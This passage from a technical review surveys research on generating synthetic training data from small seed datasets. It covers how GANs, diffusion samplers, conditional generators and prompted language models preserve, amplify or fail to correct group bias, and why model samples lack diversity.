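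The number of added images may also have contributed. With 500 extra images, a previously rare breed had more than three times as many training images as a common one, and nearly all of the rare breed's images were derived from the same 20 or 50 photographs. Ordinary rotations and colour changes widened the gap almost as much as FastGAN did, although less consistently. Gupta and Brown did not try adding fewer images.

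The benchmark also cannot show that diffusion models are better than GANs on small seeds, because only the diffusion model was pretrained. Stable Diffusion had probably learned a lot about Bengal and Persian cats before it was fine-tuned on the seed photographs. FastGAN had to learn what a cat looks like from 20 pictures, although Gupta and Brown cite a minimum of about 100. It would be fairer to train both from scratch or pretrain both on the same pictures. Running Stable Diffusion without the LoRA step would also have shown how much the seed photographs contributed.

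Gupta and Brown suggest that GAN augmentation becomes harmful somewhere between 20 and 50 images per class. They tested only those two sizes, on different breeds, and describe the boundary as a hypothesis.

### Sampler settings

How biased a trained diffusion model's images are depends partly on the settings of its sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture step by step. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) found that changing these settings could make the bias stronger or weaker than in the training data.

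In one experiment, researchers trained a model on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, which appeared behind it in, for example, 90% of that digit's images. They measured the same percentage in the generated images while leaving the model unchanged.

One influential setting is the guidance scale, w. At each step the network makes one prediction with the requested label and another without it, and the sampler combines them:

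guided prediction = labelled + w × (labelled − unlabelled)

A higher w makes the picture match its label more closely, but also makes it more typical of its class. If most sevens in the training data have a rose background, a higher w makes a generated seven more likely to have one. The generated digits had their usual colour less often than the training digits at low w, and more often at high w.

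The number of steps had a similar effect in most of the experiments. The bias among the digits was lower than in the training data with few steps and higher with many. Roos and colleagues suspect that coarse steps introduce numerical errors, which shift some samples from common results towards rarer ones. Adding fresh noise during sampling also changed the bias, but only when it was added while the model was settling the background colour. These explanations are still hypotheses.

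They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they varied the number of steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about 5% to a little over 1%. The pictures stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the matching share in the model's training data, so the result shows that the settings affect the gender balance but not that the model amplified an imbalance in its data. They cite earlier work by Seshadri and others, who compared generated images with the training data and found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from comparing short test prompts with the longer captions used in training.

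The digit experiments are the strongest evidence, because the bias of the training data was known and a program could read the colours directly. For a third dataset, of faces, the paper gives the original bias as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another, so it is hard to tell whether a given result is above or below the original bias.

Developers usually choose these settings for image quality and speed. They can also generate a few hundred images at several settings, count the rare groups in each batch, and record the settings they use. Lower guidance may bring back some rare cases but reduce image quality, much like the effect of a higher temperature on text.

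### Rebalancing with a conditional generator

A developer can also set the proportions directly with a conditional generator, which produces samples with requested attributes. If the seed has few rural patients, the developer can request enough to match their share of the population. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) tested this approach on chest X-rays in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* and found that it improved the classifiers on average, even though the generators had learned from biased data.

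They used a public collection of 187,000 X-rays and created a false link between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. At a bias level of 0.95, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had the disease. A classifier trained on such images can use signs of sex as a shortcut. They trained a type of variational autoencoder on the biased images and generated one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. They then trained a classifier on both sets and tested it on real, unbiased X-rays.

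They scored the classifiers by AUC, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Across 21 combinations of bias level and amount of labelled data, the average was 78.9 without augmentation and between 79.8 and 82.3 with it, depending on the method. Some individual scores got worse with augmentation. For example, one method lowered the score from 85.1 to 83.5 when every image was labelled and the bias level was 0.9.

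The method works because the developer can separate what each kind of patient looks like from how common each kind is:

p(image, disease, sex) = p(image | disease, sex) × p(disease, sex)

The second factor is wrong in the biased collection, so the developer replaces it, but the first factor still has to come from the data. Conditioning corrected the skew at a bias level of 0.95, where the generator had some diseased men and healthy women to learn from. At a level of 1 it had none, and conditioning could not fill the gap. The score stayed near guessing, rising from 50.3 to at most 52.7.

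The developer also has to decide what happens to the other attributes when one of them changes. Older people in the collection had pleural effusion more often. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three rules for making, say, a diseased version of a healthy patient's X-ray:

- The deterministic rule changes the disease and keeps every other attribute as it was.
- The undirected rule also adjusts anything statistically associated with the disease, so the patient tends to become older.
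- The causal rule adjusts only the effects of the disease, such as a smaller lung volume, and leaves age alone.

Under the undirected rule, the synthetic patients with the disease were mostly old and the healthy ones mostly young. This strengthened the link between age and disease, which the generator had not been asked to change. On X-rays from a second collection, the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 8.7 points without augmentation. With newly generated images, it fell to 5.2 under the causal rule, 5.5 under the deterministic rule and 7.0 under the undirected rule. The causal rule needs a correct causal graph. In a test with artificial digits, reversing the graph's arrows removed the rule's advantage.

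Editing real X-rays gave more realistic images than generating new ones, and tended to work better when many images had labels. Generating new images worked better when few had labels, because editing could only vary those few originals.

The collection was large, so these results are weak evidence about a seed of fifty images. Even when only 1% of the images had labels, the generator could learn what chests look like from the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not report a comparison with duplicating the real images of diseased men and healthy women or giving them more weight. That comparison would be useful because, in the studies Kulynych and colleagues reviewed, duplication often worked about as well as generation.

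Conditioning a generator on a group label controls the group's share of the output but does not ensure variety within the group. A GAN conditioned on sex could produce the requested number of women and still generate nearly the same woman each time.

### Choosing by seed size and pretraining

The number of rare examples matters more than the size of the whole dataset. The pet benchmark had almost 5,000 training photographs, but FastGAN learned each breed separately and had only 20 photographs of Birmans to learn from. A single conditional generator trained on all the breeds could have learned what fur and ears look like from the more common cats, though Gupta and Brown did not test one.

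Training a generator from scratch is hard to justify with only a few dozen examples. Adapting a pretrained one is more promising if its training data covered similar cases. Cat breeds are common on the web, but a rare tumour or an unusual factory defect may hardly appear there. A developer can check this coverage by prompting the unadapted model for the rare kind and showing the results to someone who knows it well. If the model produces a generic cat for every breed, twenty seed photographs may not be enough to correct it, and collecting more real examples would be better.

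With hundreds or thousands of varied examples, training from scratch becomes more reasonable. When rare cases matter, a diffusion or likelihood-based model is usually safer, although theory supports this better than the available experiments do. If the rare groups have labels, the developer should condition the model on those labels and choose each group's share of the output. A GAN may still be useful where speed matters, provided someone counts the rare cases in its output.

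For tables, the developer can list every category and important combination in the seed before generating, then check that each one appears in the generated data. A conditional generator can produce any that are missing if the seed has enough examples to learn from. A pretrained language model may help with very small tables, but it brings its own biases (see "Prompting a language model with a skewed set of examples").

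With any generator, a sensible first test is to add a modest number of synthetic examples and compare the result with training on the real data alone and on the real data with the rare cases duplicated. An overall score can hide harm to a small group. In the pet benchmark, FastGAN made the classifier worse at recognising the rare breeds, while accuracy on the other breeds barely changed.

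## Prompting a language model with a skewed set of examples

When a developer prompts a language model with rows from a small table, the model picks up their pattern (in-context learning) and fills in everything else from its prior. The output can therefore reflect skew in the examples, the prior, or both.

### How the examples and the prior combine

In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens and colleagues describe the blend with an approximation:

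output ≈ (1 − α) × prior + α × Φ(examples)

Φ stands for what the model infers from the examples, which may not reflect them accurately. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on k, the number of examples. Recasens and colleagues use the formula to reason about the problem and do not estimate α.

Suppose a model with no examples makes 12% of its patients rural, and a developer shows it 80 records of which 40% are rural. If α is 0.7 and Φ leaves the share unchanged, the rural share of the output is

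0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 40% = 31.6%

Bayesian statistics gives a reason for α to grow with k. If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, its prior would count as some fixed number of imaginary examples, m, and the weight would be

α = k / (k + m)

An α of 0.7 with 80 examples means m is about 34. With 20 examples, α would fall to 0.37 and the rural share to about 22%.

In simple cases, language models learn from examples in a prompt roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several small open models a list of coin flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Three flips improved the predictions a lot, but even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's true bias. The models also gave more weight to recent flips. If each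 example counts 5% less than the one after it, 80 examples carry only as much weight as about 20 equally weighted ones, so a developer should shuffle the rows between requests to avoid always favouring the same ones.

The model's prior matters most for whatever the prompt doesn't specify. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five language models answers to personality questionnaires and had them write matching personas. The personas from all five models skewed towards young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners with centrist or progressive views.

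### Group shares

Recasens and colleagues tested four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. They mainly used Adult, a public dataset of American census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In each prompt, they included 20, 40, 60 or 80 example rows and asked for two new ones.

The first test used rows that the model itself had written and varied only the share of Black people among them. In all four models, the share in the output rose almost linearly with the share in the prompt. The formula predicts a straight line with a slope of α. In the rural example, each extra 10 percentage points in the prompt would add 7 percentage points to the output.

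In every model, the output also moved closer to the prompt as the number of examples rose from 20 to 80. The team measured how far the prompt and the output each were from a reference, which they made by showing the model an unaltered set of its own rows. This kept the effects of format and prompt length from counting as bias. The slope of the output's distance against the prompt's distance rose steadily with the number of examples. Qwen-70B almost exactly copied the prompt's proportions.

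Because the examples were the model's own rows, they matched its usual output except for the altered share. This isolated the effect of that share but made the test somewhat artificial. Real rows differ from the model's usual output in many ways at once, so a skew in them may carry over less regularly.

### Outcomes that stay skewed in balanced groups

Balancing the number of men and women does not prevent bias if the examples link sex to an outcome. In a second test, Recasens and colleagues told the models to write equal numbers of rows for each group, but varied the share of women with high incomes in the examples while keeping the men's share at 50%.

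The share of high earners among the generated women followed the share in the examples, while the men's share stayed near 50% in Mixtral. The effect was stronger with 80 examples than with 20. Qwen-70B reproduced the link between sex and income most strongly and barely changed the men's incomes. In the smaller Mistral-7B, some of the change spread to the men. Larger models were thus better at copying the specific bias in the examples.

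The third test hid the bias in combinations of sex and race. Suppose a prompt contains equal numbers of people in each of four groups, with these shares of high earners:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing the examples by sex alone or by race alone shows no difference. The pattern appears only when Black women, Black men, white women and white men are compared as four separate groups. Recasens and colleagues built prompts of this kind and report results for Granite-8B. Before they skewed the prompt, the four groups in the output had similar shares of high earners, between about 30% and 50%. As they made the skew stronger, the share rose for Black women and white men, and levelled off or fell for white women and Black men. The gaps between the groups were wider when the prompt contained more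 examples.

A small seed can contain a weaker version of this pattern by chance. With 20 people in each group and a true rate of 50%, each group's observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 11 points.

### More examples copy a bad seed better too

Adding examples pulls the output away from the prior and towards the seed, so it helps only if the seed is the better of the two. Suppose 20% of the real population is rural. With the values of α calculated above, the rural share of the output would be:

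| Seed | Prior | Output with 20 examples | Output with 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% (correct) | 16% | 13% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

More examples improve the output in the first row and worsen it in the second. The generated data can become more like the seed in both cases, so a developer cannot distinguish them by that change alone.

*TABGEN-ICL*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, found that showing a model randomly chosen rows lowers the quality of the tables it generates, and introduced a method that selects real rows over several rounds. If this selection makes the output resemble the seed more closely, the output will also reproduce the seed's skews more closely.

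### When prompting amplifies a skew

The third row of the table shows amplification. The seed falls 10 points short of the true rural share, while the output falls 15 points short with 20 examples and 12 with 80. As long as Φ copies the share faithfully, the output lies between the prior and the seed, so it can be further from the truth than the seed only if the prior is even further. A developer can find the prior's share by running the same prompt without examples and counting the groups in a few hundred generated rows.

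The share tests on census data mostly show inheritance, and incomplete inheritance at that, because the output approached the prompt's proportions from the side of the prior. Another experiment by Recasens and colleagues gives a less reassuring result. They showed each model 80 real rows, generated 5,000 new ones, and trained a classifier on them. One source was COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records used to predict reoffending. Another was a table of diabetes patients. The gaps below compare African-American defendants with others, and people aged 21 to 30 with everyone else. Each is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' rates of reoffending or diabetes:

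| Source of training rows | COMPAS: gap in generated rows | COMPAS: gap in predictions | Diabetes: gap in generated rows | Diabetes: gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | 13 | – | 29 |
| Granite-8B | 13 | 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 5 | 25 | 19 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 34 | 70 | 37 |

Three of the models generated COMPAS rows with gaps between groups close to the gap a classifier learned from real data. Qwen-70B's gap was far larger. The 80 seed rows may have had an unusual gap themselves, but with about 40 people in each group, chance would typically shift it by only about 11 points. Qwen-70B therefore probably amplified the gap, perhaps because its prior already linked race with reoffending. It was also the best at copying group shares from the prompt, so a model that passes a check on shares may still exaggerate differences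 between groups.

The classifiers did not always learn the whole skew. Qwen-70B's diabetes rows had a gap of 70 points, but the classifier trained on them had a gap of 37, only 8 more than the classifier trained on real data. If developers train new generators on such output, the skew can change from round to round, as with the generated biographies in "Mixing synthetic with real data and repeating the process".

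Language models still have a clear advantage on tables this small. On the census data, classifiers trained on rows they generated scored between 0.64 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Four conventional generators, including a GAN and a diffusion model, learned from the same 80 rows, and classifiers trained on their output scored between 0.45 and 0.57. Training on real data gave 0.85. Some of the language models' advantage may come from having seen this widely used public table during pretraining. The comparison also did not include a classifier trained on the 80 real rows alone, so it does not show that adding generated rows would have helped.

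Amplification could also come from Φ. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 100 coin flips, one at a time. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. If models overshot in the same way with patient records, a prompt with 75% urban patients could produce more than 75% even if the prior was balanced. But predicting a coin flip is much simpler than writing a table, and Recasens and colleagues did not see a general overshoot in their share tests.

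Some claims of amplification use a different baseline, the same model without examples. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues compared how language models classified the emotion in a sentence with and without examples. With an unlucky draw of examples, the model OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%. Guo and colleagues call this amplification because the gap was larger with examples than without. They did not measure whether that gap was larger than any skew in the examples.

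### Evidence from other models

The four models in the tabular tests are fairly small and old, and the results for more recent models come from different tasks. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce artificial survey answers. The answers overestimated vaccination rates whether the prompts included a few examples or none, so a few examples were evidently not enough to overcome the models' prior. Prompts based on clusters in the survey data came closer.

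In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple measured a correlation of at least 0.90 between a model's original biases and its biases when prompted, even when they varied the make-up of the examples. An earlier version, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found that neither the number of examples, from 3 to 30, nor how stereotypical they were significantly affected this correlation.

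This does not necessarily contradict the near-linear transfer in the tabular tests, because the two kinds of study measure different things. If a model's biases about three occupations fell from 10, 20 and 40 points to 5, 10 and 20, the correlation between the old and new biases would be perfect even though every bias had halved. The Apple studies also tested question answering rather than data generation, and used fewer examples than most of the tabular prompts. Together, the results suggest that examples can shift a model's output a long way without erasing the pattern of biases in its prior.

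### Rebalancing the examples

Recasens and colleagues tested several changes to the prompt on sets of examples that they had deliberately skewed. They assumed that the developer has no other data, so the developer can rebalance the examples only by leaving some out.

The simplest method is to include the same number of examples from each group in the prompt. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. It also leaves few examples when the seed is small. If 8 of 80 patients are rural, a balanced prompt has 8 rural patients and 8 urban ones. With 16 examples, the α in the rural example falls to 0.32, and the prior of 12% lowers the rural share of the output from the intended 50% to about 24%. Balancing the counts also does not remove a link between group and outcome, as the income test showed.

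Another method chooses a subset of examples in which each group has the same rate of the outcome. This also weakened the bias, but it can leave patterns that appear only in combinations of groups. In the table of incomes by sex and race, men and women already have equal rates, and so do Black and white people, so balancing the examples by sex or race alone would change nothing. Equal rates can also introduce bias when the groups really do differ, as with diabetes, which is more common in older people.

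A third method scores each row on how strongly its values are associated with the protected attribute, such as race, and removes the highest-scoring rows, for example the top 10%. This may discard unusual but genuine cases, which are especially important to keep when the seed dataset is small. Recasens and colleagues conclude that preprocessing the examples can reduce bias but not fully neutralise it, because the model's prior and the more complex correlations remain.

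### Asking for balance

A developer can also add an instruction, such as a request for equal numbers of positive outcomes in each group. Examples tend to outweigh such instructions. When Gupta and colleagues stated a coin's bias in the prompt, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did better but still favoured heads. Recasens and colleagues originally instructed their models to mirror the examples. Two models still copied the skew after the researchers removed that instruction.

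Newer models also have trouble following stated proportions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, and ten failed every test when each sample came from a separate request. When asked to use coat colours equally often, Llama-3.3 made 96% of the coats green. Models did somewhat better when they wrote many samples in one response, where they could take the earlier ones into account.

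A model may be able to describe the right proportions and still fail to produce them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains that giving the model step-by-step instructions for sampling does not solve this, because the procedure needs a random number and the model cannot produce one reliably.

Ordinary software can control the group shares by choosing each patient's group before prompting the model. For example, a program can pick "rural" 20% of the time and then ask the model for a rural patient, which sets the shares except where the model gets a request wrong. If the developer knows the real outcome rate for each group, the program can pick the outcome in the same way. The model still fills in the other columns, so their links with group and outcome still come from the examples and the model's prior. Repetition within each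 group is a separate problem (see "Getting varied rather than repetitive samples").

This works only for attributes that the developer can list. For others, training may help. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions, and they became better at sampling from unfamiliar ones, including in ordinary language. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) proposes training a table generator to weaken the links between protected attributes, such as gender, and a set of advantaged features, such as income, while limiting the damage to the rest of the data. Both methods require training access to the model, which many developers do not have.

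None of these methods replaces missing examples. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) found that augmentation worked less well when the smallest combination of group and outcome had very few real cases.

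## Getting varied rather than repetitive samples

A developer who needs a thousand questions for a hospital's chat service could ask a thousand people for one each, or prompt one language model a thousand times. The model's questions will usually be less varied, even if each one is good by itself, because the model starts from the same probabilities every time, while the people have different habits and experiences.

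### Why samples repeat

An instruction-trained model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that when several options should have been equally likely, more than 94% of requests produced the same one. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model opened rock, paper, scissors with "rock" 99 times out of 100.

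Much of the repetition comes from the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared stories written by five small open base models and their instruction-trained versions from 53 prompts. The instruction-trained version wrote less varied stories in all five cases. Two of the models have public checkpoints from each training stage, and in both, the largest loss of variety came from direct preference optimisation.

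Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the preference data, because the people who judge answers tend to favour familiar text. A short calculation shows how this narrows the output. Training that rewards preferred answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, ideally gives each answer y the probability

new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

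Suppose several answers are equally good, but judges give each a bonus of α × log old(y) for being typical. Then

new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, four answers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% end up with about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%.

The developer's prompts can narrow the output further. Eight seed questions, with three in each prompt, give 56 combinations, so 10,000 requests would use each combination about 179 times on average. The tabular tests in the previous section did not measure variety, but they suggest that the output would stay close to those eight questions. "Expanding small sets of instructions and principles for alignment" also discusses the choice of seeds for instruction data.

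### How the number of ideas levels off

A set of samples can miss an idea just as a small seed can miss a group. If idea i makes up a share p_i of a model's answers, the expected number of distinct ideas in k independent samples is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Suppose half of a model's answers use its favourite idea, a quarter use the next, an eighth the one after that, and so on. Suppose also that people choose equally among 50 ideas. The expected numbers of distinct ideas are:

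| Samples | From the model | From people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 50 |

Doubling the number of samples a model generates adds only about one new idea. Deleting duplicates afterwards does not help, because 10,000 samples would shrink to about 14 ideas.

A developer can estimate this curve for a real model by sorting a few hundred samples into ideas. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives the formula for a pool of N samples in which idea m appears n_m times. A random subset of k samples contains on average

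Σ_m [1 − C(N − n_m, k)/C(N, k)]

distinct ideas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) observed this levelling off in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*. They asked the model Qwen3-235B for Python exercises on a given theme and concept, such as loops in a cooking problem. Among 50 exercises, they found about 8 distinct usable ones. This figure is a Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different items in a set. It ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to the number of items, when none are alike, and gives less weight to rare kinds than a plain count does. In the example above, the effective number of ideas would be 4, however many samples the developer drew.

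### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

In *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported repetition on a large scale. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

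In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Switching models helped only a little, since answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same self-help motto word for word. In the best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form a large cluster about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

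In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the two clusters and the baseline. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also one of the most repetitive of the twelve topics they tried.

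Their second objection is to the baseline for high similarity. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among the different-idea pairs, so some of the effect remains.

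Some of the disagreement is about wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of the Hivemind paper that reports "just two primary clusters". Another version describes two visually prominent regions in the plot and says the reference is not a matched baseline.

The original study showed that repeated sampling produces very similar texts, even across models. The re-examination showed that two answers with a similarity of 0.8 do not necessarily share an idea, but it did not show that the models give varied answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that they do. A training set made from their 750 metaphors would contain 604 that mention a river.

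Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial human baseline. It compares answers from 23 open models with human answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three people answering each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as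 the human ones, but length did not explain why answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people. This supports the claim that models vary less than people do, but the study did not count ideas, so some of the difference may be a shared chatbot style.

### Surface variety in teaching materials

Texts can differ in wording and still repeat the same few kinds of content. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (November 2026), Tan, Nam and colleagues at Stanford University tested for this by comparing output from six models with 1,477 maths problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 teachers' comments on student essays.

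Averaged over the two tasks, the models' direct outputs were 78% more similar to each other in wording than the human ones were, and 51% more similar in their embeddings. Self-BLEU, the measure of wording similarity, counts short runs of words that two texts share.

The researchers then tried two prompts meant to increase diversity. One asked for 20 responses with an estimated probability for each, a method called verbalized sampling. The other asked for 20 responses that reflected diverse instructional values. The first prompt had these effects on the maths problems of the two best-known models (lower scores mean more variety):

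| Source of maths problems | Similarity of wording | Similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Human curriculum | 0.394 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 0.852 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.516 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct | 0.803 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.462 | 0.342 |

Gemini's problems became as varied as the human ones when measured by embedding similarity, but the kinds of problem changed much less. Problems that only ask for a calculation made up 49% of the human set, 81% of the models' direct output and 64% of their output with the diversity prompts. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed very rare. These figures are based on a language model's labels, which matched human labels on 88 of 100 outputs.

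Much of the new variety was in details such as names and numbers. Replacing these with placeholders removed 25% to 51% of the improvement in wording for GPT-5.2 and Gemini's maths problems.

The models had seen a description of each maths unit but none of the human problems, so the excess of calculation problems came from their priors, not from amplifying a skewed seed. Training on human examples caused different distortions. Two small models trained on the teachers' comments put questions in 41.5% of their own comments, compared with 27% in the training data. If the teachers' comments are the reference, the extra questions are a bias the models introduced. Many of the questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

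Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that simple changes to a prompt reliably raise measured diversity. They tried five rewordings, and the strongest told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. That prompt raised the score from 13.8 to 44.8 on one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, though the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

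The two studies are compatible because they emphasise different measures. Embeddings reflect vocabulary, style and setting as well as ideas, so they can spread out while the number of distinct ideas barely grows. A developer who wants to fill a coverage gap should count the kinds of case that matter for the task and use embedding scores only as a rough check.

### Sampling settings and prompts

Raising the temperature does little when one answer dominates. In some of the tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the gap in log-probability between options exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds are still about 1,100 to one. Giving the less likely of two options a 10% chance would take a temperature above 6, far higher than commercial services allow.

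When Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has no proven benefit for diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

Asking for several answers at once can help a model avoid repeating itself. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues distinguish enumeration, which asks for all the answers in one response, from iterative sampling, which asks for one at a time and shows the model its earlier answers (*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*). In the teaching study, enumeration worked best with stronger models. The two diversity prompts reduced similarity of wording by 33.6% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini but had no significant effect on the open models.

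Enumeration also avoids repetition only within a batch. A developer who sends 500 separate requests for 20 questions each may get much the same 20 every time. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to produce repeats in a longer search, and proposes a decoding scheme to prevent this.

Nguyen and colleagues prompt the model to first come up with unusual ideas about the theme, ignoring the programming concept, and then turn one of them into an exercise. This raised the number of distinct usable exercises among 50 from about 8 to about 12. Three experts who sorted exercises by hand found about 16 groups with this prompt and 9 with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Their sorting is better evidence of new content than an embedding score, although each expert judged only one theme.

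Stratifying means dividing the possible answers into topics, types of user or other categories and requesting some from each. *SimpleStrat* reports up to five times the coverage on questions with many correct answers. As with conditional generators, the samples within each category can still be repetitive. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, fixed the theme and the concept and got 8 distinct exercises out of 50. Personas can serve as categories too, but the poet prompt is weak evidence for using them this way because it gave every request the same persona. A set of personas written by a language model may also be skewed, as Amidei and colleagues found.

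A developer with access to a model's weights can change how it decodes text. Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which uses the more varied base model to guide the instruction-trained one as it writes. It usually made stories more varied while maintaining or improving their quality. The method needs both versions of the model, and the tests covered only small models and one kind of writing.

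An older study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not make generated book reviews and code varied enough. Newer results for prompting are more encouraging, but they come from different tasks and mostly show partial gains.

### Several source models

Using several generators adds variety only to the extent that their most common answers differ. The 15 models in the metaphor experiment came from three companies and still mentioned a river 80.5% of the time. In the multilingual study, one model's answers were more similar to each other than answers from different people were, and switching models closed about half of that gap.

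In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (November 2025), Schaffelder and Gatt tested what happens to a model trained on such data. They started with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human answers, and set aside a tenth for testing. They then built single-source datasets, in which a Llama 3.1 model answered every training question, and multi-source datasets, in which Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter. They made both kinds with small, medium and large source models, then used them to train Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

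One test measured perplexity on human answers, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. These are the results with source models of the same size class as the trained model:

| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One source model | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four source models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Answers from a single source made the smaller model worse at predicting human text and left the larger one about the same. Answers from four sources improved both, though less than human answers did.

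The effect on variety was weaker. Vocabulary within each answer was more varied after multi-source training, but significantly so in only two of four comparisons. Across answers, multi-source training gave the larger model slightly more varied wording and the smaller one slightly less varied wording. Neither method significantly changed the variety of meanings.

Schaffelder and Gatt also had the trained models choose the better of two news summaries. Before training, the 8B model strongly favoured summaries by Llama, with a bias score of 0.258, where 0 means no preference. The score fell to 0.193 after training on data from one source, 0.159 with four sources and about zero with human data. Mixed sources may therefore help a developer who plans to use the model as a judge (see "Expanding a small set of human preference judgements", which also covers the variety of responses shown to human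 judges).

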